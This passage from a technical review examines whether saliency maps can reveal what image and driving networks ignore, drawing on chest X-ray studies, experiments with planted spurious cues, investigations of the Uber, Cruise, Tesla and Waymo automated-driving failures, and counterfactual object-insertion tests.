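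The results for findings that the network did not report bear more directly on omissions. Enrichment scored 0.351, 0.300 and 0.221 on these, all well below chance. In Hanoi, a randomly chosen missed finding had a more concentrated map than a randomly chosen correct negative about 78% of the time. An alarm for maps that strayed outside the chest would therefore have flagged mostly correct decisions. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the missed findings as near misses, with evidence in the right place but too little of it to cross the threshold. The margin, which requires no map, identified the missed findings with scores between 0.697 and 0.842.

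Some misses had little to do with what the network used. At Stanford, the convolutional network detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs (edema), compared with 42.4% at the training hospital. It still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well, so the main problem was a threshold that didn't suit the new hospital, and a saliency map would not reveal that.

The study used the whole chest as its reference, so a map that highlighted the wrong lung could still get a high enrichment. A reference that outlined the disease might reveal more misses. But when a hospital uses the system on a new patient, nobody has outlined the disease yet, and a radiologist who had would no longer need the map to find it.

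### Gaze and vision-language models

Recent work compares human gaze with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such models can predict where people look when they search a scene, even when the object they are searching for is absent. The models had not been trained on gaze data. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention* (2026) found that the regions GPT-4o identified in safety-relevant scenes broadly matched human gaze.

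This could make reference maps much easier to produce. Predictions for absent objects would be especially useful, because a driving network should respond to places where a pedestrian might step out as well as to pedestrians already in view. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* suggests a similar use in automated driving, but notes that this would first require tests on moving scenes.

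Agreement with human gaze does not show that a model uses the same regions when it decides how to drive. A model might correctly mark a pedestrian when asked where people would look, but give the pedestrian no weight when it plans a route. Testing the planner requires measuring what affects its plan.

Two datasets capture human attention closer to the moment of decision. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven collected people's predictions and frame-by-frame gaze for traffic scenes with and without accidents, and used them to evaluate vision-language models. *Seeing What Matters* studied how human and AI attention differ just before a crash by putting 71 drivers in a virtual-reality scene where trees suddenly block the safe branch of a fork and the other branch leads off a cliff. Because *Mind the Gap* recorded predictions, a reference could be built only from viewers who foresaw the accident.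 This would remove some unhelpful gaze, though successful viewers also look at things they don't need.

### Searching without a reference

Often nobody has a reference to compare the map with, and an engineer looks through saliency maps for anything odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works by planting faults in the training data. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dog breeds, and hand X-rays from which a network estimates the stage of bone development. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

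To check that each network had learned the planted cue, the researchers added the cue to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the cue, they called it spurious. For a normal network, this figure had to be below 10% for every cue.

Spurious cues matter in a search for omissions because a network can learn them instead of the proper evidence. If a hospital tag is enough to identify a class, training does little to make the network learn what the bones look like. The 85% test does not prove that this happened, since a network might use the bones when there is no tag, and the tag might override them when there is one. But if inspection cannot reveal a bright, foreign object that dominates the output, it is unlikely to reveal that one dark area among many should have been bright.

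Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, the index of visual similarity from the randomization tests. The table gives their results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, image with tag, against a map showing only the tag (known cue) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
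| Spurious against normal network, images without tag (unknown cue) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal against spurious network, images with tag (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network, image with tag, against a map showing only the tag (false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the maps highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to include it in the image. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to include it.

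The last row is the most worrying because its networks did not use the tag, yet their maps still resembled a picture of the tag alone. On the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient map resembled that picture more closely than the spurious network's did (0.76 versus 0.71). An engineer could easily reject a sound network on this evidence. As with leaky gradients, the same kind of error could also hide an omission by highlighting a feature that the network ignores.

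The second row covers the case where an engineer doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. A high value means that the faulty network's maps look normal. Guided Backpropagation clearly fails here, but the other three methods score below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity. Their conclusion that the maps give no warning therefore doesn't follow from these numbers alone. A better argument for it is that maps from two sound networks can also differ after retraining, so an engineer who sees a difference still doesn't know that anything is wrong.

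The researchers also tested two alternatives to saliency maps. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with examples, such as "hospital tag". When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both, with fewer false alarms than the saliency methods. It had trouble with the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the spurious and normal networks looked alike. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. For spurious networks, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but the researchers had to know which test images to examine.

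### Information that people do not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that these tests underestimate how much information the maps contain. They first applied the SSIM measures to heatmaps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the test for a known cue, where a perfect method scored 1, so the measures barely distinguish a perfect method from a useless one.

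Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not. They gave the classifier saliency maps from 70 networks of each kind, labelled as spurious or clean, then tested it on maps from the other 60. An accuracy of 0.5 would mean the classifier did no better than guessing.

The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and the maps from Integrated Gradients.

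| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes, no cue visible | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes, no cue visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a spurious network almost perfectly from maps in which a human saw nothing suspicious. It could do so even when the image lacked the cue and came from an unrelated class. Learning the shortcut had apparently also changed how the network processed images without the cue.

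This corrects the claim that saliency maps contain no information about hidden cues, but it doesn't help much with a fault that nobody has thought of. The classifier needed a different kind of reference, 140 networks with known answers to learn from. One could train a similar classifier on maps from driving networks known to use or ignore pedestrians, but anyone who already suspects that a network ignores pedestrians can test this directly by adding a pedestrian to the scene. The method has also yet to be shown to work on images more complicated than coloured shapes.

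People do much worse than the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw only the classifier's predictions, and others also saw one kind of explanation. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

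| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median rating of the spurious network was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without it, whether or not participants received a warning. The normal network's median rating was 4 both with and without SmoothGrad when there was no warning. With a warning, it was 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 without it, so the maps had some effect in the right direction. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rated the spurious network negatively.

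A plausible map can also give people false reassurance. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* includes a classifier that uses colour to tell cats from dogs. Its maps highlight the animal's face and body, where the colour is, so they look like the maps of a good classifier. In another example, half the cat pictures in the training data had a watermark. The network then mistook many cats without watermarks for dogs, but very few of the maps highlighted the corner where the watermark would have been. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are "not very good at highlighting what's missing", though it adds that poor training may explain some of these errors.

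Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which showing explanations to expert users, in this case clinicians, did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the planted-cue design to vehicles by adding a marker to cars in one detector's training images but not in a control's. To test for omissions, researchers could train one detector on street scenes without labels for wheelchair users and another with those labels. People would then inspect the maps without knowing which group had been left unlabeled.

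### Matches and mismatches that mislead

A saliency map can match a reference even if it contains no information about the network. This can happen because of edge tracing, leaky gradients, or position, since many objects tend to appear in the same places. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured the effect of position by drawing a box around the bright part of each map, then moving the box elsewhere without changing its size. If the moved box matches the radiologists' box as often as the original does, the map's position does not improve the match.

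With class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, the original boxes overlapped sufficiently with the radiologists' boxes 48% of the time, averaged over eight conditions, compared with 37% for the moved boxes. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met one of the two overlap criteria in every case, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven conditions, depending on the network and the criterion. Qiu tested radiologists' markings in the same way on another dataset, and they reliably beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight conditions that could be tested.

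Qiu also made maps without using the classifier, by marking whatever looked unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. These matched the radiologists' boxes 50% of the time, about as often as the class activation maps did. Multiplying the two kinds of map raised the figure to 60%. Although the combined maps located disease better, they explained the classifier less well. Of the three methods Qiu compared, they agreed least with how the classifier's output changed when parts of the image were covered.

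Driving has similar regularities, since pedestrians often appear near kerbs and crossings. An auditor can check whether these explain a match by comparing each saliency map with reference maps from other frames. If the saliency map matches those about as well as the one for its own frame, the match is weak evidence that the network used the pedestrian in that frame.

A mismatch can also mislead, because a network whose maps match radiologists' boxes less often may classify almost as well. At the training hospital, Chapagai and colleagues' two networks were almost equally good at ranking X-rays with disease above those without, with average scores of 0.847 and 0.837. Yet the brightest point of the map fell inside the radiologist's box for 49% of findings with the convolutional network and only 19% with the transformer. Grad-CAM works poorly on this transformer, so some of the gap probably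 comes from the saliency method.

A network may also reach the right decision from evidence that the reference leaves out. Suppose the car ahead stops for a pedestrian, and the network brakes in response to that car's brake lights. The saliency map is dark over the pedestrian, but the mismatch does no harm in this frame. It would be dangerous if the network also ignored the pedestrian with no car in front. To check for this, one can remove the car from the scene and run the network again.

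## What investigators found in automated-driving failures

Official investigations have traced several automated-vehicle failures to the point where the system lost information about the road. The published findings in the four cases below come from logs, video and company documents, not saliency maps, so any claim about what a map could have added is an inference from how saliency methods work.

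### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her.

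The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software combined their data, labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted the object's path. It based the prediction on the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) and on a goal that went with the label. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The table shows how the label and the predicted path changed.

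| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
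| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. A single position gives no velocity, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software used the goal for that label and predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the next lane. In both cases, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

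The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's velocity that they would cross the road, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks.

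With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, the woman was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design allowed. This triggered what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

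The logged speeds suggest that the car had room to stop if it had braked earlier. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from 44.8 mph (20 m/s) takes about 42 metres, with 26 metres covered while the braking builds up and 16 at maximum deceleration. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, would have left ample room to stop. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 46 metres away, and a correct prediction would have left barely enough room.

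The SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash even without such an early prediction. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking active, the SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo and Uber considered the braking system incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because their radars used the same frequencies, so Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving.

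The sensors had detected the woman in time, so the decisive omissions in the automated system were in the software's design. The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. This is compatible with the omissions in the software, because the design relied on the operator to handle situations the software could not.

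A saliency map might have helped explain why the labels kept changing. A map for "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds could have shown which laser reflections made a woman with a bicycle resemble a car. But a map can highlight a person even when the software mislabels them. It also would not have revealed the rules that discarded her tracking history and delayed braking. Engineers wrote those rules, so a hazard analysis of the design could find them without running a network. The discarded positions were no longer inputs to the path prediction, so a map of those inputs could not have shown them as having low saliency. For the same reason, a map could not have shown the oncoming car outside PRIMA's 30-metre range.

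A map over the camera images could even have misled an auditor. In the forward camera recordings, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, and by then radar and lidar had been detecting her for more than three seconds. A map of an earlier frame might have been dark over her because the pixels contained so little to use, and the auditor could have blamed the network for ignoring her.

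### The Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released Quinn Emanuel's report in a filing with California's utilities regulator, with a redacted copy of Exponent's report as an appendix. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports.

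The taxi began tracking the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her. She first crossed the taxi's lane. During the 2.6 seconds she was in it, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths the taxi predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

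The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi lost track of her 2.0 seconds before its own impact, and from then on it tracked and classified her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent's analysis, the taxi would have avoided hitting her if it had braked at that moment. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, and it sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. It sent the command because it detected "occupied space" in front of the car, which the software could do without recognizing a person. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

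Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That fairly describes the taxi's approach, but Koopman's timeline shows that it does not hold for the last two seconds.

The software classified the frontal collision as a side impact. It relied on the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the collision, when the taxi's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. Because of this classification, the taxi tried to pull over to the kerb, and it began to move a twentieth of a second after stopping. According to CGTN (2024), the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because of an error in the taxi's estimated location.

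The pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It stopped the taxi because a wheel was slipping, but did not identify the trapped pedestrian as the cause. If it had not stopped, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. According to Cruise's description of the defect, which the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), quotes, the problem could occur after a taxi hit someone who was close to the ground in front of it.

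A saliency map would probably have been more useful here than in Tempe, because one of the failures involved an object clearly visible to a camera. An engineer could run D-RISE on the frames from the left side camera, with "person" as the target, to look for signs that the detector had some evidence of one, though a flat map would not prove that it had none.

The software that classified the impact would need a separate test. If it received only tracked objects, the untracked legs were not among its inputs, so its saliency map could not show them. One could instead add a tracked pedestrian at the right position to the recorded data and check whether the software still reported a side impact.

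The earlier acceleration shows that a saliency map that highlights the pedestrian is not enough either. The taxi's prediction was about the pedestrian, so a correct map of that prediction would highlight her, even though the prediction led the taxi to speed up. Koopman judges this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. The law sets out what the car should do, and a statement of which pixels matter could not replace it.

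### Tesla in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It relies on cameras alone to detect the road and other traffic. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD crashes in glare, fog, dust and similar conditions. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury, and six more recent incidents that might be related. FSD's degradation detection system allegedly fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

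In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Losing track of a car and never detecting it are different failures that require different evidence. If FSD lost track of the car, it had the information at some point, as Cruise's system did. If it never detected the car, either the image contained too little information or the network did not use what was there. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for material that could help distinguish these cases. For each crash, it requests vehicle logs, video with and without the system's annotations, a recreation of what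 the driver's screen would have shown, and a rendering of the planned path. The plain video can show whether the car ahead was visible, and the annotated video should show whether the system reported it.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognize at all. For those it can recognize, the agency asks how long the system takes to do so after an obstruction comes into view, and how long after that it alerts the driver. An alert just before a crash counts as a detection in the log but does little to help the driver.

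Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA closed the first phase of the investigation, it noted that Tesla has also publicly described a "direct photon-counting" capability, which Tesla says eliminates the degradation from glare. In its July letter, the agency asked for a technical description of this capability, test results and the software versions that have it. The agency was still collecting evidence at the time and had not concluded that the cars were defective.

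If glare completely hid the car ahead in a camera frame, a saliency map for braking would be dark where the car should be. This would not show that the network had ignored the car, because the pixels would contain no trace of it. The system would have needed to use the glare itself as evidence that its view was unreliable.

If the degradation detector produces a score, an engineer could compute a saliency map for that score in a frame where the score stayed too low. A map that was dark over the glare would suggest that the detector was not responding to it, though saturation or cancellation could also make the map dark there. A simpler test would be to add increasing amounts of glare to a clear video and record when the warning appears.

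Saliency maps might also be useful as a second alarm, like ThirdEye in the driving simulator. But drivers may start ignoring the alarms if as many are false as ThirdEye's were, and ThirdEye's simulator tests cannot show whether such an alarm would have worked in the nine Tesla crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

In many parts of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

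NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, the agency cited a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, documenting 19 violations (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when children were getting on and off buses.

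Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause the company identified. The driving system was designed not to get in the way of certain priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car yielding to a school bus would sometimes calculate that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the way.

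The car had yielded to the bus, so the system had information about it. The system then put clearing the way, a sensible goal in other situations, above staying stopped. Waymo removed that priority for buses with their signals active.

A saliency map could easily have looked reassuring. A correct map would highlight the bus for the decision to stop, and might highlight it again for the decision to drive on, because the supposed need to get out of the bus's way was a reason to move. A signed map, which distinguishes evidence for a decision from evidence against it, might have shown the stop arm counting against moving and the bus counting in favour. Even then, the engineer would need to know that the stop arm should take priority.

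Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It reported no collisions. But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo taxi passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

The taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Because a person supplied the wrong information, a saliency map of the driving network could at most have explained why the system needed help. If the system had an "active signals" score, a map for that score might have shown whether the flashing lights and stop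 arms influenced it.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. Anyone who built a reference from those drivers' behavior would have concluded that driving on was normal.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, recall query RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

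Most incidents came after the remedy, but this is weaker evidence that the remedy failed than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the updated software had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened, so even a much lower rate of violations could have produced most of the total. Comparing the rates would require the number of incidents in each period and either the distance driven or the number of buses encountered. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total count is hidden.

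Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, but citations are also an incomplete record. The first known event that Waymo attributed to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

The later incidents may also have several causes. The remedy may have fixed the fault described in the recall but left others, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent. A count of buses passed cannot distinguish these possibilities, but logs of what the system predicted and which goal it followed could, if they record the reasons for each decision as well as the car's movements.

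### What the logs left out

A log records what a system reported, so investigators can use it to establish that the system detected an object and later discarded the detection. The NTSB could do this for the Tempe crash because Uber handed over comprehensive data and played back the sensor readings for investigators. If the system never detected an object, the log has no entry for it, and investigators can discover the omission only by comparing the log with independent evidence.

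Cameras on the school buses in Austin provided such evidence by recording passing vehicles. Independent records also helped show what the operator was doing before the Tempe crash. She told investigators that she had been attending to a tablet that displayed the route and let her report events. The tablet recorded no interaction during the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme.

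A recording can also end too soon. Within seconds of the San Francisco crash, the taxi sent remote staff a 3-second video that covered only the collision. A 14-second video that Cruise used that night also ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but Quinn Emanuel found that nobody was notified until 6:28. An engineer had already used technical data from the remote assistance centre to report at 3:45 that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Saliency maps computed from the first two clips would not have covered the dragging, which was the most serious failure.

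Companies may also be unable to find all the relevant crashes in their own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period, and no one can check a crash for something the system ignored if the crash was never identified.

### What redaction hides from outside auditors

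Cruise redacted Exponent's report to protect confidential business information. Koopman could still establish from the published version that the taxi stopped tracking the pedestrian and misclassified the impact. One redaction covers the direction she was moving when the Nissan hit her, which matters for judging whether the taxi could have predicted her path.

Companies and regulators still hold other important evidence. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA calls an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to understanding the limits of a camera-only system, but the letter does not reproduce it. The crash logs and annotated videos that NHTSA requested would be even more useful to an outside auditor looking for omissions.

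Crash reports normally don't contain everything an auditor needs to compute a saliency map. Gradient methods require the network's weights, and masking methods require the ability to run the network many times on altered inputs. Both require the original sensor data and the exact software version, because a later version may use different features. Without these, an auditor can check whether a company's explanation is consistent with the published timeline but cannot test the explanation itself.

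Even an unredacted saliency map would not solve this problem if a company supplied only the finished image. An auditor would also need to know which output the map explained, which method and baseline produced it, and how the company chose the frame. A map of the Cruise taxi's front camera 10 seconds before the crash might look excellent but would be irrelevant to how the system handled the legs beneath the car.

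### Cases that reach an investigator

These four cases are not a representative sample of automated-driving failures. Two involved severe injuries to pedestrians, one involved a set of reported crashes, and the fourth involved school buses with cameras. If a car overlooks a pedestrian who steps back in time, there may be no crash or complaint, and so no reason for anyone to inspect the log. Investigators also learn most about systems that keep detailed records, and in those records a discarded detection is much easier to find than an object the system never detected.

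The Tempe, San Francisco and school bus cases show that information can get lost after detection. They don't show how often this or any other kind of loss occurs, so we can't conclude from them that perception is rarely at fault.

Earlier records can be just as poor a guide to what a system ignores. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the Tempe crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the fleet had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, none of which involved a test car hitting a person crossing the road. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalized it. In the other two, the test car hit a bent bollard and a parked car.

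## Testing by adding, removing and changing objects

An engineer who suspects that a driving network ignores pedestrians can add a pedestrian to a recording of an empty road, keep everything else the same, and run the network on both versions. Unlike a crash investigation, this test isn't limited to scenes that happened.

Let *D* be the distance that the planned path covers in the next four seconds. The test measures a paired difference:

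$$\Delta = D(\text{pedestrian}) - D(\text{no pedestrian})$$

Suppose the plan for the empty road covers 20 metres, and the pedestrian stands 11 metres ahead. To stop safely, a metre short of the pedestrian, the car needs a plan of at most 10 metres, so Δ must be −10 or lower. If the new plan covers 19 metres, Δ is −1. The network responds to the pedestrian, but it shortens the plan by nine metres too little, and the car hits them.

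A saliency score doesn't show whether the model responded strongly enough to an object. A pedestrian who scores 2 on a map for "brake" contributed 2 to the logit relative to some baseline, but no particular score guarantees that the car will stop. The paired difference compares the same road with and without the pedestrian and measures the result in metres. Somebody still has to specify what the car must do, but that is easier than specifying which pixels should matter, as a reference map requires.

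Letting a saliency map choose the edits would defeat the purpose of testing for objects the model ignores. *SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues) generates altered driving scenes that reverse a network's decision, and penalizes changes outside the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. The penalty helps find small changes that matter to the network, but it steers the search away from anything the network ignores.

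### Six driving models and an obstacle

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on six recent driving models. Four are vision-language-action models, which adapt a model trained on images and text to output a driving path. The other two are world-action models, which start from a video generator.

The researchers rendered a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real recordings, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. They put each object where the recorded car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. They used 3,228 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset.

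Write *S^O* for the original scene, *S^E* for the edited one, and *y^O* and *y^E* for the model's plans in each. For any safety measure *M*, the effect of the object is

$$\Delta M = M(y^E; S^E) - M(y^O; S^E)$$

Both terms use the edited scene, so the second scores the original plan against an obstacle that was not in the model's input when it made that plan. This score shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the obstacle.

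The main measure on NAVSIM is the share of plans that avoid an at-fault collision and stay on the drivable area. The table shows how many percentage points this share rose by when the object was two seconds ahead.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
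| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The two Alpamayo models ran with an unfamiliar camera set-up here. On the NVIDIA scenes, which resemble their training data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained up to 35.7 points, but even in that best case 62% of its plans were unsafe.

The task was reasonable. A car travelling at speed *v* towards an obstacle τ seconds away needs a deceleration of *v*/(2τ) to stop in time. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, a car two seconds from the obstacle needs 2.8 m/s², far below the 8 m/s² that a car can reach on a dry road.

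The Alpamayo models also write a short explanation before they plan. For most inserted pedestrians, the explanation mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, yet in most cases the plan did not slow enough to avoid a collision. The pedestrian evidently affected the text but had too little effect on the planned path, so a saliency map for the text could correctly highlight the pedestrian without revealing the planning failure.

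### Repeated queries

After proving their impossibility theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a brute-force test, which changes a feature many times and runs the model each time to see whether the output changes. They also calculate how many runs this takes.

Suppose a feature can vary over a range of length δ, and the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature. If the output moves by ε at some value, it must also move at least a little at nearby values, over a stretch about 2ε/*L* wide. Each random query lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(*L*δ), so the chance of detecting the effect in *n* queries is

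$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The procedure never gives a false positive. With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and an output change of 1%, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries have a 92% chance of finding the effect. If *L* is 100, a 90% chance requires about 575 queries. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

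Searching over the 2,000 pixels of a pedestrian is therefore infeasible. Inserting a whole pedestrian treats those pixels as a single feature that is either present or absent, so the test takes only two runs, one with the pedestrian and one without. But the result holds only for that pedestrian, in that place and frame.

### Inserting objects to test detectors

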